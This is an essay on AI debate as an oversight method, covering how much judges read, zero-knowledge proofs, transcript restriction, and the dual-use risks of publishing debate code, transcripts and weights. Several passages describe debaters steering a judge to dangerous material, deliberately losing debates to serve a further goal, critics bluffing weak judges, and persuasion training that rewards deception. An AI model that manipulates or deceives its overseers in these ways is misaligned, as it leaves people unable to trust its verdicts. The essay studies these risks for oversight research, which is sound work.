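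Hiding text also protects less than it seems to, because debaters can describe what they don't reveal. In the cat-and-dog photograph game, each player may reveal only one pixel, but Alice can say that some other pixel is green. If Bob knows this is false, he can win by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't reveal it, the judge can believe Alice. Irving and colleagues use this to show that the one-pixel limit hardly weakens the game, but it also gives the judge reliable information about pixels that nobody revealed. Similarly, an unchallenged summary of a hidden paragraph could be as useful to an attacker as the paragraph itself.

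### One document out of a million

The halving method from the prime-counting game shows how little a judge may need to inspect. Suppose an archive holds 1,048,576 (2²⁰) documents, and Alice says that exactly 5,000 of them fit some description. Bob disagrees, so Alice gives a count for each half of the archive, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after 20 halvings, a single document is left. The judge checks 20 sums and reads only that document.

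The debaters choose which document the judge opens, and a dishonest debater has the most control over the choice. If Alice's total is false, she decides which half to put the error in, and Bob has to dispute that half, because he would lose by disputing a correct count. If her total is true, Bob can dispute whichever half he likes. Either way, the liar loses once the judge reads the document, but can make sure it is the most dangerous one in the archive. If the judge instead opened a document at random, and ten in the archive were dangerous, the chance of opening a dangerous one would be about 1 in 105,000.

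This behaviour is inferred from the rules, and no known experiment has produced it. A debater whose only goal is to win would have no reason to do it, but one with some further goal might accept losing one debate to advance that goal.

The judge could prevent this by choosing documents at random, but that would take far longer. If the archive contained one wrong entry, a judge opening documents in random order would read about half of them on average before finding it. Debate saves effort because a debater who knows where the problem is can point to it, but this also lets the debater decide what the judge sees.

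### How little the judge has to read

Theorists have studied the judge's workload mainly because human time is expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read each contract in full would cost far too much. Under the paper's protocol, a person would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

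These protocols treat the task as a long computation that sometimes needs a human judgment. The debaters predict these judgments from what they learned in training, and the verifier (the judge's role in this theory) asks people only a fixed number of questions. In the simplest version, for a task that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T* and the verifier's to *S* log *T*. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

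The debaters must be able to write out reasoning for the whole task that people could check with enough patience. One of the models may therefore write down all of its reasoning, even though a person reads only a few sentences of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also propose to keep running debates after training, without human feedback, and to trust one model's output unless the other points out a flaw. Transcripts would then accumulate during deployment, which the 2018 proposal avoids.

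In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read. They prove that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for any problem that debate can efficiently decide. They put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a computation is a circuit of about a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the gate's output and its two inputs, or 23 bits in total. But Alice has written about a million bits, and the researchers state that their measure excludes the transcript's length.

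They also describe an older method, in which the debaters take turns tracing a path from the circuit's final gate back to one bit of the input. The judge reads the whole path and that one bit. If the million gates are arranged in 1,000 layers, the judge reads about 1,001 bits and the debaters write only about 1,000. Cross-examination saves the judge far more time, but the older method leaves much less in the archive for someone to steal. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models can be this economical.

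A 23-bit limit would also restrict what the judge could learn, since a set of instructions can't fit in 23 bits. But human judges read sentences, which carry far more information, and even a single bit may be enough to convey whether an attack would work.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses "sensitive" to describe an argument whose conclusion changes if only a few of its supporting claims are wrong, not to describe confidential material. Suppose the majority of 99 published papers decides whether a statistical assumption is justified, and Alice says that 66 of them support it. If the majority is really against her, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of those at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If she had claimed only 50, a single error could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing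 that Alice's argument is too sensitive.

Each supporting claim may rest on further claims, so the debate can continue for several levels before a person judges one claim at the bottom. If the chance of success is at least one in four at each of three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. About 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim rested on 99 others, there would be 970,299 claims at the bottom, and the judge would see at most 190 of them.

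This is many more than one, but Bob is meant to draw the claims at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument. If software drew them for him, neither debater could simply lead the judge to a chosen document. Alice would still write the claims, though, and could put dangerous details in many of them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and cannot see how people reach them. This limit applies to the combined number of questions from Bob and the judge. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the number of questions humans must answer to one, but the debaters' work would grow with the size of the whole tree of claims.

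Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In one of their settings, the result of a task stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it are wrong, so the verifier can spot-check them. Their protocol with the fewest checks for this setting requires a number proportional to one divided by that fraction. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the judgments, the verifier checks a constant multiple of 100 judgments, however long the task is.

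The verifier chooses where to look, so the model has much less opportunity to steer a person towards something dangerous. But the method doesn't work for tasks where every judgment matters. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the verifier has no shortcut for some computations of this kind. A procedure that fails if any one step is wrong would be hard to spot-check for the same reason.

### Proofs that teach the verifier nothing else

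These protocols all limit how much the judge reads, but none makes what the judge does read harmless. A zero-knowledge proof gives a stronger guarantee, because the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

In one example, a colour-blind judge holds a red ball and a green ball that otherwise look identical, and Alice says that they differ in colour. In each round, the judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of getting 20 rounds right would be 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct replies, the judge has good reason to believe her but still doesn't know which ball is red.

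The judge could have written the record of this exchange without Alice, by tossing a coin 20 times and writing down the correct reply after each toss. The record therefore can't contain anything that the judge learned only from her. Cryptographers use this idea to define zero-knowledge. They look for a simulator, a program with no more computing power than the verifier, that never talks to the prover but produces nearly the same conversations. In the version that Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use, the proof is zero-knowledge if

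½ Σₘ |P(real = *m*) − P(simulated = *m*)| ≤ ε,

where *m* runs over all possible sequences of messages and ε is a small number.

Suppose only three conversations are possible, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in reality and 48%, 31% and 21% in the simulation. The differences add up to 4 percentage points, and half of that is 2. Someone who saw one conversation, equally likely to be real or simulated, could correctly guess which it was at most 51% of the time. The condition must hold for every true claim and for every verifier, including one that breaks the rules to learn more.

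The debate about the combination lock is far from zero-knowledge. A simulator given only the verdict that the lock was unsafe could not produce Bob's explanation of how a thief finds each digit. Hammond and Adam-Day compare seven protocols in a table and mark standard debate as lacking the zero-knowledge property. Only two of the seven have it, and both are their own new designs. One uses a single prover and the other uses two provers with the same goal, so neither is a debate between opponents.

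The version with one prover has three verifiers:

- The main verifier questions the prover and decides whether the claim is true.
- Another verifier also questions the prover, and tries to produce conversations that are hard to imitate.
- The simulator tries to imitate those conversations without any contact with the prover.

The prover tries to convince the main verifier but loses reward when the simulator does badly, so it has a reason to avoid saying anything the simulator could not have written. Hammond and Adam-Day apply this requirement to false claims too, which the usual definition does not, and they give the simulator the correct answer. They prove that if a problem has a zero-knowledge proof, a certain kind of equilibrium in this game gives one, but not that training will reach that equilibrium.

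They tested the idea on small networks that had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from the labels on their points. The data consisted of 10,000 artificial graphs with about ten points each. When they raised the penalty for conversations that the simulator couldn't imitate, the gap between real and simulated conversations generally narrowed, which suggests that the prover was leaking less.

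This is encouraging but limited. The researchers plotted the average gap, but the definition depends on the largest gap for any claim. They measured it against the verifier they had trained, and a more capable one might have learned more. In a more realistic experiment, GPT-4o helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini decide whether programs met their specifications, but the researchers discuss only the accuracy results, not leakage. They also caution that the methods lose their cryptographic strength when applied to machine learning.

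Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might stop people from copying a model by questioning it repeatedly. Using them to protect dangerous knowledge is an inference from that suggestion, and it faces several obstacles. One is that even a perfect proof reveals the answer. Learning that a lock can be opened in two minutes may be enough to encourage a thief, and if the question is how to open the lock, the answer is itself the hazard.

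The verifier also sees the question from the start, and in the code experiment the question included the program. A zero-knowledge proof about a dangerous plan would therefore hide the prover's reasoning from the verifier, but not the plan itself.

Human judgment creates another problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs apply to precisely defined tasks, and don't hold in general when solving the task involves querying a black box, such as a person. If a person's judgment decides the question, that person also has to see what they are judging.

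*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a narrower result about judges who stop a review early because they have seen enough. If the full review is zero-knowledge for a judge who follows the rules, the shortened review is too, provided that its record is easy to compute from the full record. The result doesn't cover a judge who breaks the rules to learn more.

### Restricting readers and records

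Until a protocol of this kind works in practice, developers can limit who sees a transcript, what it contains and how long it is kept. No known study has compared these measures in debates on dangerous subjects, so the evidence about their drawbacks is indirect.

Vetting judges keeps transcripts away from people the developer has no reason to trust. Irving and colleagues already wanted to select judges for ability, citing research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how well people could evaluate an argument without being swayed by their own beliefs. Tests of those traits don't show who can keep a secret, and requiring both ability and discretion would leave fewer candidates. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of three judges is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time. A developer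 that could clear only one person for a subject would lose that gain. The cleared judges would probably also be the developer's own staff, which would make it hard for outsiders to check their verdicts.

AI judges would spare people from reading most transcripts. Irving and colleagues expect such a judge to need less ability than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. But weak AI judges can fall for bluffing, as in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, so somebody still has to read some transcripts to check the judges. If a debater uses a trick that fools the judge in one in every 1,000 debates, people who read 100 debates at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. They would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

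Redaction, or removing dangerous passages before the judge sees them, could reduce accuracy the most. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges managed without the full source because the debaters could quote from it. But the researchers also say that, at worst, their judges can decide only when one side has given positive proof of its case. If the dangerous passage is that proof, redaction removes the evidence the honest debater needs. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two players can't usefully debate a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

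The experiment with handwritten digits suggests that debate can tolerate a general reduction in what the judge sees. With four pixels instead of six, the judge's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points when the pixels were random, but by only 3.7 points when debaters chose them. Redaction would probably reduce accuracy more than this, because it targets particular evidence, and debaters have no substitute if only one passage proves the point. A person or model would also have to read the full text to decide what to remove.

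A developer could instead divide a transcript among several judges so that none of them sees the whole procedure. Saunders and colleagues tried something similar in 2020, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, each of their judges saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

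Restricting or deleting logs doesn't change verdicts that judges have already given, but it makes later investigation harder. A developer that deletes its transcripts can't find out why a judge chose the wrong side or whether a debater had been manipulating judges for months. The check that Holland and colleagues proposed for hidden signals also needs a record of many steps. Keeping the logs in locked storage that records who opens each file would still allow most of this work, but someone could steal the archive.

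## Publishing debate research compared with other dual-use research

A developer can restrict access to an archive of transcripts and later change who may read it, but it can't recall a published file once others have copied it. But publication also lets other researchers check the work, and other companies can make little use of an oversight method they don't understand.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to prevent the misuse. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication and whether attackers could apply it. They also consider whether defenders already had the knowledge, how many people would start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

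The six tests used here adapt those questions and add two, about copying and about undoing a release.

1. How specific is the material? A working recipe helps a misuser more than a general idea.
2. How easily can someone copy it?
3. What else would a misuser need, such as money, skill or equipment?
4. Do defenders gain from it?
5. Is it already available?
6. Can the publisher undo the release?

Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. An original insight helps people just short of the research frontier. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help anyone who can't afford the training.

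The fifth test is easy to abuse. Researchers sometimes say their paper can do no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing, or because it adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both excuses and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Debate projects build on each other's data and methods, so a series of releases could together reveal something that no single team would have published.

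The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of science. This matters for debate, whose main purpose is to stop AI systems from misbehaving on their own. A paper could help propagandists slightly more than it helps their opponents and still be worth publishing for what developers learn from it about supervision.

### What a debate project can release

Theorems are the safest kind of debate research to publish. A proof that honest debaters can win an idealised game is easy to copy but contains nothing to run, so anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to build everything else. Holland and colleagues' result on hidden signals is probably the closest to a hazard, but they published it with a check that limits those signals, so people who run debates learned of the flaw and a partial remedy at the same time.

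A protocol is more specific, since it fixes the prompts, the order of turns, the length limits and the reward. Kenton and colleagues published their prompts and explained their scoring. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each solution, the solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. But their problem set and training algorithm were proprietary. A well-funded laboratory could probably rebuild the experiment from the description, but a lone fraudster could not.

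Misusing that protocol would also take more than new prompts. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, and its best accuracy was close to that of a solver with normal instructions. The results for the critic were less reassuring. With a weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. Someone misusing the protocol could therefore exploit a weak judge, but would have to change the reward to get a solver that prefers wrong answers.

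Transcripts vary the most in how harmful they could be. Arnesen and colleagues printed debates about short stories, including one over whether a fictional family travels through space as missionaries or to make money. Nobody can do much harm with the facts in that debate, but a debate about a weapon might give a skilled reader all the information they lacked. Transcripts can also serve as training data, and Arnesen and colleagues used those from two earlier projects this way. Open science is meant to allow such reuse, but the original researchers had no control over it.

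Authors can sort transcripts before releasing them. They could publish the debates about short stories and withhold any about weapons. This would barely hinder other researchers, because they can study most questions about debate using harmless subjects.

Publishing trained weights leaves a misuser the least work, since running the model takes only a computer and a prompt. How much the weights add to what a misuser could already do depends on the fifth test. A small debate model from 2024 offers little that today's public models don't, while a debate-trained version of a leading model might offer a lot. If a company offers only online access, it can still withdraw the model.

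### The open code for training debaters

Arnesen and colleagues made all their code public. It is a working system for training a language model to win over a judge, so it scores high on the first test. One part of it improves on a standard training method called direct preference optimisation. The standard method records only which of two speeches was better. The modified version also uses how much better it was, by setting a target for how often the model should prefer the first speech:

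P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the judge's confidence in the debater's side after each speech, and γ is a constant that the researchers choose. If γ is 5 (an invented value) and the two speeches leave the judge 80% and 60% confident, the target is 73%. If the judge's confidence is 61% and 60% instead, the target is 51%, so the model learns almost nothing from a near tie.

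The change made debaters more convincing. Two variants beat the standard method in 71% and 67% of debates, and narrowly lost to the variant the team adopted. The paper, which was about oversight, therefore also described a better way to train persuaders. But Nvidia had independently published a very similar technique for general training at about the same time, so someone intending misuse could have found the main idea elsewhere.

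The code and the 8-billion-parameter model that training starts from are free to copy. The judge was harder to obtain because it was tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI can refuse a customer or retire a model. A misuser could now probably replace it with an open model, but finding a judge that resembles the intended victims would be harder. The original judge was trained on people's verdicts on debates about short stories, from which a misuser could learn little about persuading voters or pensioners. But the method needs no list of correct answers, so it would suit someone who didn't care what was true.

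Oversight researchers outside the large companies gain most from the release, because they can check the result and try other judges without writing everything from scratch. The release looks reasonable given the small model and the modest improvements it achieved. It would be much harder to defend if it had included a leading model and a judge built to imitate a particular group of voters. If the team deleted its public copy of the code, any copies other people had made would remain.

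By the same reasoning, DeepDebater's release deserves a little more caution, since it came with a ready-made process for finding evidence on political subjects.

### Whether better oversight speeds up AI

Publishing debate research could also do harm if readers use it for ordinary commercial aims. If debate lets a weak judge train a strong model on questions that people can't grade, it may help every developer build more capable systems sooner. Some would reply that developers will build those systems anyway, and that it would be worse if nobody could supervise them. No known writer has made either argument about debate specifically, but debate researchers have supplied the premises for both.

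Kenton and colleagues expect that rewards from AI judges could become the main way of refining models on tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research or summarising long documents. They describe using one generation of models to judge the next as "a natural way that AGI [artificial general intelligence] development could proceed". If they are right, a method that keeps the judge reliable would help developers build more capable models as well as control them.

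The same paper also supports the reply, since a model that learns to exploit a judge's mistakes may end up misaligned. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would not make models weaker and counted this as a safety benefit, whereas people who raise the objection see it as the problem.

The measured boost is small so far, about 2 percentage points of best accuracy in the mathematics experiment. Learning was also slower with debate. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Developers would do better to use an automatic answer checker where one exists.

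Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the finding that the critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. This could make long training runs practical on tasks where they currently go wrong, which is the risk raised in the objection. The experiment used mathematics, however, and nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to tasks without an answer key.

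Whether the objection or the reply is stronger depends mostly on what developers would do without debate. Suppose that, without debate, a developer would train on such tasks using a poor judge with probability *q*, and otherwise wouldn't train on them. Suppose also that the poorly supervised system would cause a harm of 10 and a debate-trained one a harm of 4. The expected harm without debate is then 10*q*. If publishing debate makes the developer certain to train a system with it, the harm is 4, so publication is better whenever *q* is above 0.4. If debate provided little more than false reassurance and reduced the harm only to 9, *q* would have to be above 0.9.

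These numbers are invented, and they don't include the harm from faster progress leaving everyone less time for other safety work. Developers already train models with AI judges, which suggests that *q* is fairly high and supports the reply. The objection would be stronger if debate made possible kinds of training that no developer had been able to do before.

### Software flaws and staged release

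Computer security has the most settled customs for publishing dangerous knowledge. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, then the public once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosure usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers might well have found the flaw without the researcher's help.

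In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, then released them in stages. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an idea from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. One of them pointed out that software security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too much on the comparison with computer security. They also doubt that one successful copy proves withholding is futile, because the most capable attackers may need no help but many others have less talent and computing power.

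Some security flaws outside AI are also expensive to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out the master key for a large building from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy he knew of was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

A staged release of a debater would have the same problem, because the delay is useful only if somebody can repair the weakness in the meantime.

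### The bird flu papers and US policy

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December, a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full, one in *Nature* in May and the other in *Science* in June. *Headwinds and harm* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), by a virologist who is critical of such experiments, traces the whole controversy over dangerous "gain-of-function" research to this work.

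The papers were specific, and no one could withdraw them. But anyone misusing them would also have needed a specialised laboratory and the skill to use it, which a software release doesn't require. Scientists disagreed, and still do, over how much such work helps to prepare for a pandemic. The advisers became involved only after the viruses existed and the manuscripts were written, so they could influence only the text.

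US policy then moved the decision to an earlier stage of research. The government issued policies on risky biological research in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, an executive order gave the White House's science office 120 days to revise or replace it. Within days, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would no longer accept applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The 120 days passed without a new policy. The American magazine Reason (2025) quoted a geneticist who had advised the NIH and saw no practical reason for the delay.

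The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, such as helping it spread, if serious harm to society could follow. A new independent body must review any project that only might have such an outcome, to check that it doesn't fall under the ban. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, says the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

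Before applying for funding, scientists must state in writing whether their project falls into either category. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists answer no. A team that unexpectedly finds itself doing banned work must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to do so can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

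The policy's definition of serious harm "could include an information hazard", and its safeguards for risky projects include warning journals before submitting a manuscript. It suggests that editors consider stricter review for such papers, but doesn't order them to withhold anything.

The rules did not take full effect at once. NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept flagged projects on hold until the agency set its own requirements. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November as the planned date for implementing the policy.

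It also reported an objection from the American Society for Microbiology that the broad categories could stop research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria.

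None of this restricts debate research. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, even work that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. If two AI debaters produced such a design during a debate, the policy would apply once someone proposed to make it in a laboratory. A White House group is to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

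Debate researchers could still copy the timing by asking an outside reviewer, before a training run, to look at the subjects of the debates, the people or models who will judge them, and what the team plans to release. That would be easier than arguing about finished transcripts. But the complaints about vague wording would probably return, because there is no list of properties that make a persuasive model more dangerous, comparable to the one biologists can give for a virus.

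### The drug-discovery experiment

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a hazard that came from a small change to a useful tool. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland had invited a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how others might misuse its technology. "The thought had never previously struck us," the paper says. To prepare, the company changed software that normally penalises toxicity so that it rewarded it. Within hours the software had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules, though nobody made any of them.

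A debate system might need even less changing than the drug software to be misused. The drug software had to pursue the opposite of its usual goal, while a debater is already rewarded for convincing someone. Neither a list of molecules nor a persuasive speech does harm by itself, since someone still has to make the chemical, or find an audience for the speech and a way to profit from it. Urbina and colleagues warn that companies that make chemicals to order are weakly regulated, so they don't consider the need to make the chemical a sufficient safeguard.

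von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This is the fifth test, and it has some force. If dangerous chemicals are already known, finding new ones may add little to what an attacker can do. Most of the paper's value lay in warning companies that, like this one, had never thought about misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that such warnings are redundant when everyone already knows the danger. That probably applies to the general warning that AI can persuade people, but less to particular findings, such as a critic learning to bluff.

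Urbina and colleagues also proposed a compromise that would suit debate research. Scientists could let the public use a model through an online service and provide the code and data only on request. Other teams could then study a trained debater without having a copy. The operator could close the service if it caused trouble, and would at least know who had received the code and data.

### Whether people can be patched

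Coordinated disclosure depends on a patch being available, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that most weaknesses exploited by AI have one, because the weaknesses often lie in ordinary social habits. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive on the telephone with artificial speech, exploiting the old and useful habit of recognising people by voice. Some researchers had suggested warning the public about fake content, but people who heed the warning may also stop believing things that are true.

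The habit that a persuasive model exploits may be even more valuable. If AI persuaders succeed mainly by supplying factual claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, they mostly exploit people's willingness to change their minds when given a lot of apparent evidence. Without that willingness, people couldn't learn from anyone. A better fix would help people tell true claims from false ones, but education has long tried to do that, and it can't be done quickly.

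Institutions can limit the damage without changing anybody's psychology. A company can refuse to transfer money based only on a phone call, and a social network can restrict accounts that send thousands of messages. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a solution is easier to spread when one organisation can impose it centrally. These measures work well against fraud, but they do much less about a conversation that seems honest and leaves a voter misinformed, because there is no later step at which somebody could check the claim.

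Software that detects manipulation might also help, and it could include a critic trained in debates. But publishing a detector also lets attackers see what it misses. In tests of Grover, a model built in 2019 to generate fake news for research, articles that the detector let through were harder to detect unless it was trained on many new examples. Detection can also be intrusive, since catching fake voices might require monitoring private calls.

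By contrast, developers can patch AI judges by retraining them, as Arnesen and colleagues did, or by changing the rules, as Kenton and colleagues did with their word limit. A paper that exposes a flaw in an AI judge therefore resembles a software bug report, and teams that use similar judges can act on it at once. A record of which false arguments deceive people is closer to the master-key paper, because many readers could use it and few could do anything about the weakness.

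Researchers could reasonably publish freely on tricks that fool models and be more careful with tricks that fool people. Some tricks may do both, though, and there were hints of this in the pilot study of sneaky provers.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this view on examples rather than measurements, and wrote before current language models existed. For debate research, their conclusion seems most plausible for publishing strong trained debaters and transcripts that record what changed people's minds, and least plausible for publishing theorems and flaws in AI judges.

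### The cases compared

All the entries in this table are judgments based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Release | How specific? | Easy to copy? | What else would a misuser need? | Do defenders gain? | Already available? | Can the publisher undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate theorems | Low | Yes | Nearly everything | Somewhat, through better protocols | The ideas usually are | No, but there is little to undo |
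| Debate protocols | Medium | Yes | A model, a judge, data and skill | Yes | Partly | No |
| Code for training a small debater | High | Yes | A judge that resembles the audience | Yes, mainly outside researchers | Similar methods are | No |
| Transcripts on harmless subjects | Low | Yes | A model to train | Yes | Several sets are | No |
| Transcripts on dangerous subjects, or showing what changed people's minds | High | Yes | Possibly very little | Little more than from a summary | Mostly not | No |
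| Weights of a strong debater | High | Yes | A computer and an audience | Somewhat | Unclear, since nobody has compared it with ordinary models | No, unless users only have online access |
| H5N1 papers, 2012 | High | The text, but not the virus | A specialised laboratory and training | Disputed | Not at the time | No |
| Drug-discovery paper, 2022 | Medium | The idea is | Software, chemical skill and materials | Yes, as a warning | Many toxic chemicals are | No |
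| Software flaw after coordinated disclosure | High | Yes | Often little | Yes, because a patch exists | Often, since others can find it | No, but the patch removes most of the danger |

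## What debate researchers and laboratories have said and done

Researchers who publish a debate system usually discuss harm in a short ethics or impact statement near the end of the paper. The dangers they discuss vary a great deal, and some of the best-known debate papers don't mention that anyone might misuse a persuasive model.

### Ethics and impact statements

Hammond and Adam-Day, who designed the zero-knowledge protocols, write that training in their kind of game revolves around getting a powerful prover "to at least partially deceive or mislead the weaker verifier". They add that making powerful systems as persuasive as possible could lead to people being manipulated, even if the systems only practise on other AI systems.

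The goals in their simplest game show why. Let *e*₁ be the verifier's error rate on the true claim it handles worst, and *e*₀ its error rate on the false claim it handles worst. The verifier tries to minimise *e*₁ + *e*₀, while the prover tries to minimise *e*₁ − *e*₀. The prover therefore gains whenever the verifier accepts a claim, true or false. If *e*₁ stays at 10% and the prover learns to raise *e*₀ from 20% to 40%, the verifier's loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the prover's falls from −0.1 to −0.3.

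The verifier learns alongside the prover, and the theoretical goal is a verifier that no prover can fool often. Until training reaches that goal, it rewards the prover for getting false claims accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day's general definition, which also covers debate, requires some conflict between the goals of provers and verifiers. They published their code, and the only precaution they recommend is keeping the concern in mind as AI systems become more capable.

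In the impact statement of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues warn that supervision, if applied incorrectly, can make malicious behaviour harder to detect. They cite research on deceptive models that stayed deceptive through safety training, and recommend caution. They don't discuss misuse of persuasive models, although their results give them reason to. When they optimised consultants to be more persuasive, the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. They suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so optimisation mainly let them explore deceptive approaches. They also published their code.

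Kenton, Siegel and colleagues filled in a checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They wrote in their ethics answer that their work exists to prevent ethical and societal risks and "presents none in itself". They were also asked about the work's positive and negative broader impacts, but listed only benefits, such as keeping humans in control of superhuman AI. They answered a question about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse by saying that the paper poses no such risks.

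That answer is defensible for what Kenton, Siegel and colleagues released. They trained no debaters and published some example transcripts but no code. The checklist also says researchers needn't mention every harm a generic algorithm might speed up, only direct paths to harmful uses. However, they meant the study as preparation for training debaters. They also suggest repeating it with models that have had no honesty training, because such training may hold back the dishonest side. Those models would be better at lying, so the same answer would be harder to justify.

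Arnesen and colleagues trained a debate model that, by the end of training, won 82.5% of debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. They write that it may be feasible to train "much stronger persuasive models" with larger models and more computing power, but they don't call this a goal or a danger. The main text of their paper has no ethics or impact statement.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro and colleagues mention that models could subtly manipulate ordinary users who talk to them. They also suggest telling human judges that models may argue more elaborately for positions they don't hold. This would improve the judges' verdicts but wouldn't warn ordinary users.

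Researchers who study debate for purposes other than oversight have been more explicit about misuse. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a paper on evolving debate strategies, acknowledges in its ethics statement that persuasion can reward deception, and that someone could use the method to train models that manipulate other systems or get around safeguards. Roush and colleagues devote a section to these dangers. They expect intelligence agencies and militaries to take an interest in systems like theirs, and warn that quoted evidence can make an argument seem more legitimate than it is if nobody checks where the evidence came from.

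*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studies panels of models that debate one another without a weaker judge supervising. Its tests include attempts to convince models of wrong answers. The researchers discuss how others might misuse these tests and restrict access to the materials. They also worry that readers could treat their scores as a ranking of which models are easiest to mislead.

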